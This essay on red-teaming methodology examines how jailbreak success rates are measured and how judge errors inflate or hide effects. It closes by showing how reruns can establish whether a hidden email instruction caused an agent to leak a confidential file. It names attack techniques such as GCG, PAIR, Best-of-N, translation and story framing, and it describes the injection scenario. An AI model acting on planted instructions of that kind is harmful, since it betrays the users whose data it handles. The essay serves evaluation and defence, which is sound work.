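TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), explain in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that they later found a software library had overridden the seeds they set. As a result, the test attacks presented their data in orders already used in TAR's training. In new runs, the protection mostly held for 500 training steps regardless of the order, but it varied at 1,000 steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a later study of such defenses, concludes from this that developers should test a defense under many plausible conditions before releasing a model's weights.

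Attacks as a group have held up better. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplemented 30 published attacks and got success rates that averaged only 0.26 points above the reported ones. If the winner's curse had inflated most published rates, the new ones should have been clearly lower. But the differences for individual attacks ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a typical gap of 5.7, so a new test could easily reverse the order of two attacks that are a few points apart. The paper reran whole attacks, which can have stable success rates even when the prompts they find are unreliable.

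### Attackers who need only one success

Arguably, none of this matters to an attacker, who needs a prompt to work only once and may even benefit from randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that defenses relying on randomness can be more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying.

The objection holds for an attacker who wants information. Someone who has obtained working instructions for a weapon can save the reply and never use the prompt again. For this attacker, the relevant measure is the rate of success within K tries, compared with a baseline given the same number of tries, and the retest rate of the successful prompt is irrelevant.

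Even so, the tester has to make sure that the one success was real. Over 1,000 tries, a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 will flag at least one 63% of the time, even if the model never fails. A single flagged reply from such a search is therefore weak evidence that the model can fail. Reproducing the failure gives much stronger evidence, which Kaur puts at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure gives a false positive. For a single fresh retest, that would be 1,000 to 1, provided the judge doesn't repeat its mistake and a model that can fail would reliably do so again. Having a competent person read the original reply often takes less work.

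Many attackers also need more than one success. Someone who hides instructions on a web page can't choose the run in which another person's agent reads them, and someone who shares a jailbreak online needs it to work for strangers. Their success depends on how often the prompt works on a new try.

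## Errors by the judge that scores the replies

Sampling more replies reduces random error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. A judge can miss a real failure or flag a safe reply as a failure. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it flags. A "real" failure is one that a careful expert would recognize under the rule being tested, so neither rate means much if the rule is vague.

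If α is the true failure rate, the judge correctly flags a share TPR × α of all replies. The remaining 1 − α are safe, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). The tester should therefore expect to measure

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

### How a useless attack can seem to work

Suppose a model fails on 5% of replies with or without an attack, and the tester samples 1,000 replies each way. The judge handles ordinary refusals well, but the attack produces odd replies that confuse it:

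| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures in 1,000 replies | 50 | 50 |
| Share of real failures flagged (TPR) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of safe replies flagged (FPR) | 2% | 16% |
| Correct flags | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong flags | 19 | 152 |
| Measured failure rate | 6.4% | 19.7% |

The attack seems to triple the failure rate, though it has no effect. Chance can't explain a gap that large.

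Judge errors can also hide an effect. Suppose an attack raises the true failure rate from 5% to 20%, but puts the harmful content inside a story, so that the judge detects only a quarter of the failures. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the other replies, the measured rate is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 6.6%, which is almost the same as the 6.4% measured without the attack.

When the judge has the same two error rates in both conditions, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

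measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a judge's error rates are the same with and without an attack, its errors can make the attack's effect look smaller but can't create one. A tester therefore needs to know whether the error rates are the same, which overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true failure rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of the replies from each system correctly, yet the expected measured failure rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of failures and 30% of safe replies on the first system, but 76% of failures and 16% of safe replies on the second.

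They also cite real cases, including one with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Two different judges often mistook its unusual way of answering safely for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which searches a reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the reply as a failure if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. It works tolerably on unmodified requests, where most safe replies are plain refusals, but a model under attack often produces something other than a plain refusal.

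Nguyen and colleagues scored replies from three models to the same 50 requests, which gives 150 cases per row:

| | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| GCG (added string) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

With one reply per request, the scores from keyword matching and Qwen3 differ by about 5 points without an attack and by 39 points under GCG. The estimated effect of GCG is therefore 53 points with one judge and 19 with the other. Translation ranks first of the study's eight attacks when scored by keyword matching and last when scored by Qwen3. Translation had four replies per request, which raises its keyword score, but most of the gap probably comes from replies that only translate the request.

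No column in that table is ground truth. The trained classifier is stricter than Qwen3 on the story attack and far more lenient on translation, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two judges may disagree because they define success differently, and that only independent labels for individual replies can show which one is wrong.

#### Empty jailbreaks

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called such results empty jailbreaks, because the model doesn't refuse but the attacker gets nothing useful.

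To test automated judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored the replies 0.484 higher than people did on average, and its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 tended to run opposite to the human ranking (a correlation of −0.39). Their own judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. Its average score was within 0.012 of the human average.

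They also suggested that the replies were empty because attacks make models less capable. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so refusals weren't an issue. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. The same attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Newer models may cope better with strangely worded requests, so the size of this effect today is uncertain.

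#### Which safe replies fool which judge

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, measured false positives separately for five kinds of failed attack. The table shows the share of such replies that each method wrongly counted as a success. In the last three columns, the same general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, follows three different sets of scoring instructions:

| What the model did | Keyword matching | HarmBench instructions | StrongREJECT instructions | GuidedBench instructions |
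|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, then refused | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Refused, then gave general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
| Only restated the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Produced garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Misunderstood the request | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

A judge's overall false positive rate is an average over these kinds of reply, weighted by how common each is. Translation attacks produce many restatements, and attacks that use random-looking strings produce more garbled text, so the same judge will have a different error rate on each attack. The percentages are approximate, because another language model sorted the replies into the five groups and a few of the replies contained something harmful.

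Attacks also cause judges to miss harmful replies. Huang and colleagues found that replies to PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, often include safety disclaimers or an educational framing, and that judges then tend to classify them as harmless. Story-based attacks bury the harmful part in irrelevant text. Keyword matching can miss a complete set of instructions because the reply contains the word "illegally", which is on some lists of refusal words.

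The GuidedBench judge does better because it only has to check each reply for specific things that a useful answer would contain, with an average of 4.3 for each of the benchmark's 200 questions. GuidedBench scored ten attacks, and the best one averaged about 30%, although some of the attacks had reported success rates above 90% on older tests. We can't attribute that whole drop to judge error, since the questions are new and a reply that covers half of the checklist now scores 50%.

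Huang and colleagues report that the checklists also reduced the variation in scores from three judge models by at least 76%. Some of that reduction would happen anyway, because averaging several small yes-or-no decisions gives steadier scores than making one big decision.

### Judges tested against human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with people's verdicts on 596 replies, using the majority vote of three annotators. One was the HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this job. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions. Gao's published figures imply that about 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful, and they also give the false positive rates:

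| Judge | Real failures flagged (TPR) | Safe replies flagged (FPR) | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The measured rate for the same replies ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models, and a larger model would probably miss less. But Qwen2.5-7B has a false positive rate of 1%, and a tester who saw only that figure might think the model an excellent judge.

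The classifier was right about 90% of these replies. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four models. On replies to requests with no attack, its accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model, where guessing would score 50%. The other three judges tested in the paper also scored close to guessing on many combinations of attack and model.

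The title overstates the result, because the researchers only labeled replies that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) harmful. The sample therefore contains the safe replies that a judge is most likely to mislabel and hardly any plain refusals, which make up most of an ordinary test. The study still shows that a single automated flag on such replies is weak evidence of a failure. Schwinn and colleagues also found that Best-of-N, the attack that scrambles a request many times, went from the highest success rate to the lowest on one model once they accounted for false flags.

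#### Panels of judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people. One judge scored 54% of replies correctly overall, but only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a panel of five current models from five companies to recheck apparent attack successes against three Anthropic models. A success counted only if at least four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the attack and the target. The 93.8% came from the only set of runs with a different first judge, so it isn't cleanly comparable with the 15.5%. But when the first judge and the target (Claude Opus 4.8) were the same, the panel confirmed 54.4%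 of the successes from TAP and only 15.5% of those from PAIR. Relying on the first judge alone would have overstated PAIR's success far more than TAP's.

The number of votes required also affected which model looked weaker. When one vote was enough, the success rate was 10.4% on Opus 4.8 and 9.9% on Claude Fable 5.1. When four votes were required, it was 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

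The panel saw only replies that the first judge had flagged, so it could remove false positives but couldn't find harmful replies that the judge had missed. If the first judge misses more harm under one attack than under another, a panel of this kind can't detect the difference.

### Error rates borrowed from another set of replies

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports its judge's error rates along with its comparison of attacked and unmodified requests. The judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies (its FPR) and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, so its TPR is 83.6%. On the benchmark itself, it flagged 11.08% of replies to unmodified requests and 18.65% of replies to attacked ones.

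These numbers are inconsistent. With those error rates, the expected measured rate is 0.379 + 0.457α, which is 37.9% even if the model never fails (α = 0). The benchmark's rates are less than half of that.

The text describes 37.9% as the share of non-violating replies that the judge called violating, which is the false positive rate as defined here. The contradiction may come from a mix-up of definitions, since it would disappear if 37.9% were instead the share of *flagged* replies that are safe.

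The likelier explanation is that the two sets of replies are very different. MLCommons measured the error rates on 859 human-labeled replies, which came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. Many replies in the full benchmark are probably plain refusals, which the judge checks for first. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 50% of safe replies that are hard to classify. Its FPR would be about 38% on the labeled set if three quarters of the safe replies there are hard to classify, and about 6% on the full benchmark if a tenth of them are.

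If the judge flags unsafe replies at least as often as safe ones, its false positive rate can't exceed the published share of replies it flagged, apart from sampling error. Under that assumption, its false positive rate on the benchmark was at most about 11% without an attack and 19% under attack.

Judge error could still explain the 7.57-point gap between the two conditions. If the true failure rate was 5% and the judge caught 83.6% of failures in both conditions, a false positive rate of 7.3% without the attack and 15.2% with it would produce the whole gap. I have no evidence that this happened, and the larger gaps for violent crimes and weapons would require bigger differences in error. But the labeled set consisted of replies to attacks, so it doesn't show how often the judge errs on unmodified requests. MLCommons acknowledges that its judge's errors may vary between conditions and may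 not cancel out.

### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the first formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked case, the corrected rate is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 5% without the attack and (0.197 − 0.16) / (0.90 − 0.16) = 5% with it, so the false effect disappears. If the tester had used the 2% FPR for both conditions, the corrected rate under attack would have been 20%, and the false effect would have grown slightly.

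The correction works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. Otherwise, the judge's flags carry no useful information. The error rates must also come from replies like the ones being corrected, which usually means measuring a separate pair of rates for each attack, model and control condition. The formula applies to single replies, so if a request counts as broken when any of 50 replies is flagged, the tester needs the error rates of that whole procedure.

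A corrected failure rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the borrowed rates don't fit, unless it is close enough to that range to be sampling error. Applied to the MLCommons benchmark, the correction gives a failure rate of −59% without an attack and −42% with one. The gap between them is 16.6 points, which looks reasonable, so someone who corrected only the gap would not notice the problem.

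#### What the correction costs

Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies random error. For a judge with a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 37.9%, the division multiplies the standard error by about 2.2, so the tester needs nearly five times as many replies to get the same precision. The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty adds to the total:

variance ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

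Here m is the measured rate in n replies, and people labeled n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe replies to estimate the judge's error rates. In the worked case, suppose people labeled 50 unsafe and 200 safe replies. The measured rate under attack is 19.7%, give or take 2.5 points, and the corrected rate is 5%, give or take about 7 points. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from estimating the judge's error rate on the 200 safe replies, so sampling more attacked replies would hardly reduce it.

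Gao and Schwinn's team suggest the simpler correction of multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common failures are, so it carries over to other datasets even less well than the two error rates do. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% in Gao's set, where 45% of replies were harmful. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 5%, its precision would be about 24%.

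Using 83.5% in both conditions can make a comparison less accurate. If an attack raises the true rate from 5% to 30%, this classifier would measure a rise of about 20 points instead of 25, and multiplying by 0.835 would reduce the measured rise to about 17.

### Blind checks in both conditions

The safest way to handle judge error is to have people read a random sample of the test's own replies, with and without the attack. In each condition, they should read some replies that the judge flagged and some that it didn't. The true rate is then

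α = m × (share of flagged replies that are failures) + (1 − m) × (share of unflagged replies that are failures)

Suppose people read 100 of the 197 flagged replies in the worked case and confirm 23 as failures, then read 200 of the 803 unflagged replies and find one failure. The estimated failure rate is 0.197 × 0.23 + 0.803 × 0.005 = 4.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. This method takes 300 readings and uses nothing from another data set. The earlier correction needed about as many readings and gave a much wider interval. Reading only the flagged replies would save time, but the tester would then have to assume that the judge misses no failures.

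The readers shouldn't know which replies came from the attack, because someone who expects an attack to work may read an ambiguous reply as a success. The tester can mix replies from both conditions in random order and show each one beside the original request, without the attack text. Schwinn and colleagues showed their labelers the unaltered request. Blinding is never perfect, because a reply's style can reveal the attack, as when the reply is written as a scene from a novel. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want testers to report whether reviewers knew the attack or the model. An automated judge can be blinded in the same way, although someone may first have to decode a reply written in a cipher.

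People checking the judge's verdicts also need to read the whole reply. When Franco read a random selection of Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had called harmful, roughly a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the requested content. A reviewer who read only the openings would have marked these as judge errors.

Human labels also contain errors. Two experts who labeled 700 replies for GuidedBench agreed on 93.4% of them. At MLCommons, nine reviewers labeled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on the final verdict, but a single person labeled the rest. If two readers disagree about one reply in 15, a change in the failure rate from 1% to 2% may depend on a few borderline replies. For effects that small, at least two people should read every flagged reply, and the tester should publish the result with and without the disputed ones.

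## Whether the attack caused one particular failure

Suppose an attack raises a model's failure rate on some request from 40% to 45%, and thousands of runs confirm both figures. The attack works, but an investigator still can't conclude that it caused a particular harmful reply, because the model fails in 40% of runs without the attack and might well have failed that time anyway.

The probability of causation (PC) is the probability that a failure seen under attack would not have occurred without the attack. It concerns only the attacked runs that failed, whereas an average causal effect compares all attacked runs with all unattacked ones.

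Let p₁ be the failure rate under attack and p₀ the baseline, both for the same request and settings. Let b be the probability that, on a given occasion, the model would fail both with the attack and without it. The attack makes the difference in all the other failures under attack, so

PC = (p₁ − b) / p₁

Nobody can observe b, but the two failure rates limit it. It can't exceed p₀ or p₁, and it can't be less than p₀ + p₁ − 1, since two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must sometimes coincide. Putting the largest and smallest possible b into the formula gives

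1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ PC ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

where a lower bound below 0 counts as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1.

| Failure rate under attack | Failure rate without attack | PC is at least | PC is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 80% | 100% |
| 45% | 40% | 11% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 56% | 67% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 100% |

If a model fails 10% of the time under attack and 2% of the time without it, the attack very probably caused a given failure under attack. If the rates are 45% and 40%, we can infer almost nothing about the cause from them. If they are 90% and 40%, the model must fail both with and without the attack on at least 30% of occasions, so at least a third of the failures under attack would have happened anyway.

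Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, originally from 2000) that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or other kinds of data. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to outcomes with more than two values, which would suit a judge that distinguishes refusals, partial answers and full ones.

The bounds assume that the tester decides which runs get the attack. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show what can happen when people choose for themselves. In a randomized experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the drug seems to have caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among its users. Among 2,000 patients who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. At the experiment's death rate without the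 drug, 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%.

If attackers use a jailbreak only on requests that the model has already refused several times, the baseline failure rate on those requests is probably lower than in a test that attacks every request. The attack would then be more likely to have caused a given failure than the test's rates suggest.

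### The doubling-of-risk rule in court

Courts have faced the same question about drugs, chemicals and tobacco. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. If exposure more than doubles the risk (p₁/p₀ > 2), the lower bound is above 50%. The 1994 edition of a US reference manual for judges, quoted by the law blog Schachtman Law, therefore set the threshold at a relative risk greater than 2.0. The manual's second edition was more nuanced.

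A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely, because 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) makes this point about a South Korean Supreme Court decision on smoking. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, there is at least a 95% chance that smoking caused a randomly chosen smoker's cancer. But if the ratio is 1.5, the rates alone don't show whether causation is more likely than not. Similarly, the attack that raised the failure rate from 40% to 45% has a ratio of only 1.125, but it may still have caused most of the failures that followed it.

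Broadbent also distinguishes causing an outcome from being necessary for it. Smoking can cause a cancer in someone whose genes would have caused one anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. Similarly, a hidden instruction might make an agent delete a file that it was about to delete by mistake. The attack caused this deletion, but the deletion doesn't count toward the probability of causation as defined here because it would have happened without the attack. We can't identify such a case from failure rates, but we might from a log of the agent's steps.

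The answer also depends on which event is in question. Suppose an attack doubles a request's failure rate from 1% to 2%. For a single failed reply, the probability that the attack caused the failure is at least 50%. If the attacker had 100 tries and would have made them all anyway, the question may be whether at least one would have succeeded without the attack. The chance of at least one success is 63% without the attack and 87% with it, so the probability that the attack was the cause is between 27% and 42%. In most cases the attacker would have succeeded without it, though perhaps later. The delay could matter in law, since according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an epidemiology article, courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would have happened later without it.

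### What more runs can and can't settle

More runs reduce sampling error. If a tester sees 10 failures in 100 attacked runs and 2 in 100 control runs, the estimated lower bound is 80%, but its 95% interval is about 11% to 95%. With 100 failures in 1,000 attacked runs and 20 in 1,000 control runs, the interval narrows to about 68% to 88%.

They also let the tester measure each request separately, which can narrow the bounds a lot. Suppose the rates of 45% and 40% are averages over two equally large groups of requests. On the hard requests, the model never fails without the attack and fails in 10% of replies with it. On the easy ones, it fails 80% of the time either way. A failure on a hard request is then certainly due to the attack, while a failure on an easy one has at most a 25% chance of being due to it. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) similarly uses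 patients' measured characteristics to derive narrower bounds for medical studies. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can also help.

But once the tester has exact rates for the exact request, the rest of the gap stays open however many runs follow. It depends on b, and b depends on how the randomness in the attacked run relates to the randomness in the run that never happened. Here are three possible links for rates of 45% and 40%, per 100 occasions:

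| Link between the two runs | Fails both ways | Fails only under attack | Fails only without attack | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack never prevents a failure | 40 | 5 | 0 | 11% |
| The two draws are independent | 18 | 27 | 22 | 60% |
| No occasion fails both ways | 0 | 45 | 40 | 100% |

Each row gives the same failure rates, so no number of separate runs could tell the rows apart.

Under independence, which matches rerunning the request with fresh random draws, the probability of causation is 1 − p₀ whatever the attack does. A useless attack on a request that fails 40% of the time would then be the cause of 60% of the failures that follow it, and so would an extra space at the end of the prompt. This is right in the sense that a fresh draw would have ended in a refusal 60% of the time, but it isn't what most people mean when they blame an attack.

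If we assume that the attack never prevents a failure, a useless attack gets no blame, which seems more sensible. But the assumption can be false, because some attacks lower the failure rate on some requests, and even an attack that raises the rate may turn a few would-be failures into refusals.

### Reusing the sampling noise

One way to choose a link is to keep the random draws from the attacked run and change only the prompt. The result then depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four options, whose probabilities change from 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the software lays the options end to end between 0 and 1, and a draw of 0.30 picks option 2. After the change, the same draw picks option 3 if the options are in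 the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but option 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders produce identical probabilities, so no data could show which answer is correct. Option 3 is especially odd, because the change made it less likely and left option 2 as likely as before.

The Gumbel-max method avoids that oddity. For each token i, the software draws a separate random number gᵢ from a bell-like curve with a long right tail, called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

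log pᵢ + gᵢ

This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. One can then ask what would have happened without the attack by recomputing the pᵢ from the unmodified request and keeping the same gᵢ.

Suppose a reply can open with "Sure" or "Sorry", and "Sure" has a probability of 45% under attack and 40% without it. In both cases the noise is 0.40 for "Sure" and 0.10 for "Sorry". Adding the noise to the natural log of each probability gives totals of −0.40 for "Sure" and −0.50 for "Sorry" under attack, so the model opens with "Sure". Without the attack the totals are −0.52 and −0.41, so it opens with "Sorry". The attack therefore caused the model to open with "Sure". If the noise for "Sure" had been 1.0, the model would have opened with "Sure" both times.

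Oberst and Sontag proved that the Gumbel-max method has a property they call counterfactual stability: the outcome can switch from the observed option to another only if the other option has a larger ratio of new probability to old. This rules out the switch from option 2 to option 3. They also proved that when there are only two options, stability means that making an option more likely never switches the outcome away from it. For a single choice between "Sure" and "Sorry", the method therefore always gives the lower bound, here 11%.

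*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) implements the method in two open models with 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra. The researchers changed the name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new story matched the original for a few sentences, then diverged and ended differently. Across 4,000 edited replies, reusing the noise gave text closer to the original than fresh sampling did. Top-p and top-k sampling can break the stability guarantee, although replies generated with the same noise still stayed closer to the original in those tests.

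If nobody saved the noise, an investigator can infer what it might have been. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw noise values at random from those that would have produced the observed text, then rerun the changed model with them. To study an attack, an investigator could rerun the model without the attack on many such draws and count how often it refuses. Neither team tested attacks, and long replies would be difficult. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences in tokens build up quickly. After the two texts diverge, the same noise is applied to unrelated sentences, so it is probably less and less useful for working out what would have happened without the attack.

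The main objection is that the link comes from the investigator's choice of method. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that stability must be justified by knowledge of the subject and can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes a patient worse. Stability still allows a patient whose outcome was "better" without the treatment to have a "bad" outcome with it, because "better" became less likely and "bad" didn't. They also show that Gumbel-max is only one of several mechanisms that satisfy stability, so even someone who accepts stability needs a further reason to choose Gumbel-max.

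They recommend computing bounds over all the mechanisms one considers possible. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, do this for step-by-step decisions such as treating sepsis, and warn that fixing a Gumbel-max model can lead to invalid conclusions. But without assumptions like stability, their bounds tend to be loose or to run from 0 to 100%, and the looseness compounds over the steps. The bounds for a reply of several hundred tokens would probably be very loose.

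A Gumbel-max answer is best treated as one point within the bounds. The choice of link hardly matters when the baseline failure rate is very low. If the model fails 30% of the time under attack and 0.1% of the time without it, the probability that the attack caused a particular failure is at least 99.7% under every possible link.

### Rerunning an agent without the suspect text

The most useful evidence about an agent's failure usually comes from repeating the whole scenario with and without the suspect text. Suppose an agent that handles email sends a confidential file to a stranger after reading an email with a hidden instruction to do so. The investigator restores the mailbox and runs the agent 200 times with the email intact and 200 times with the instruction cut out. The agent leaks the file in 60 runs with the instruction and 2 without it. The probability of causation is then at least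 1 − 1/30, or about 97%. Allowing for sampling error, that lower bound could be as low as 87%.

The edited runs need to be compared with the intact ones. If the leak happens in only 1% of each, the instruction may have had nothing to do with it. The original leak doesn't count toward either rate, as in any retest.

Cutting only the instruction tests that instruction's effect, while deleting the whole email also removes information that the agent may have needed for its job. Replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence keeps the email's length similar. If two emails carry the same instruction, removing either one may leave the leak rate unchanged, and neither will appear to have caused the leak. The investigator then has to remove both together.

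The agent's environment is harder to reproduce. Recorded tool outputs work until the agent does something it didn't do in the original run, such as searching for a different file. After that, the agent needs a working copy of the mailbox and its tools, isolated from the real ones so that reruns don't send real files.

### Finding the step where the failure became likely

An investigator can also restart the agent from saved points within the original run and resample everything that follows. Invented results for the same leak might look like this:

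| Point from which the run continues | Leaks in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| The start | 30 |
| After the agent opens the email (step 3) | 31 |
| After it writes in its reasoning that the IT department sent the instruction (step 4) | 85 |
| After it finds the file (step 5) | 93 |
| After it sends the file (step 6) | 100 |

The leak rate jumps at step 4, where the agent mistakes the sender. Opening the email hardly changes the rate, because nearly every run sampled from the start also opens it. An investigator who looked only for the jump would blame the agent's reasoning and overlook the attack. To measure the instruction's effect, the investigator has to resample from just before step 3 with the instruction removed. If the leak rate then drops to 1%, the instruction made leaks common, and it succeeded in this run through the mistake at step 4.

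The same procedure works inside a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before it acts or answers. The investigator cuts the trace after each sentence and resamples the rest. Since the leak rate starts below 50% and ends at 100%, the investigator can shorten the search in a long run by testing the middle and then repeatedly halving the stretch in which the rate crosses 50%. Sixteen steps then take about four tests instead of sixteen. The rate may cross 50% more than once, in which case this search finds only one of the crossings.

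Automated tools are meant to find the decisive step from the log alone, which would take far less computation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, October 2026) compared such methods with rules that ignore the log and always pick the first, middle or last step. After correction for multiple testing, a method beat the best such rule in only 6 of 30 comparisons, all of which involved finding errors in math solutions rather than agent failures.

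Much of the difficulty comes from how the failures were labeled. In most of the failures in the researchers' customer-service tests, the agent gave up, and the labels by convention marked the step where it gave up as the decisive one. On three sets of these failures, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while a method based on the model's internal activity was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. When the researchers told a judge model, Mistral-Small-24B, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose on both sets where they tried this, but it was still less accurate than always naming the last step.

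Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to check whether each failure had a decisive step, meaning the earliest action after which the correct steps could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

The 6 in 30 result is less damning than it looks. Several published systems that the researchers didn't run beat the simple rules. One names the right step 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. The failures also didn't involve attacks. An attacked agent usually does something definite, such as sending a file, so its failures may be easier to label. But identifying the step where the agent sent the file wouldn't explain why it did so. An investigator can use an automated guess to decide where to start resampling, but then has to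 test that guess with the reruns.

### What to log

All of these methods need records that someone must save before the failure happens:

| What to save | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, word for word, including the system prompt and any hidden text | Remove the suspect passage and rerun |
| The model version, sampling settings and filter decisions | Rerun under the same conditions |
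| Tool outputs, and copies of files, databases and the agent's memory at each step | Restart from the middle of the run |
| The random generator's state at each token | Reuse the sampling noise |
| Earlier tries, including refusals | Judge the attacker's whole effort instead of one selected success |
| The judge's version and verdict | Check that the failure was real |

A seed alone isn't enough to reuse the noise because, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, an edited run can contain a different number of tokens, so the random draws no longer line up. Saving the noise would take one number per token in the vocabulary at every step. Instead, they save the random number generator's state at each step and recreate the noise from it. In PyTorch, this takes about 16 integers per step.

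Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't get the generator's state. They usually can't infer the noise either, because they don't have the probabilities of all possible tokens. They can still do removal reruns and calculate the bounds if they start before the company updates or withdraws the model.
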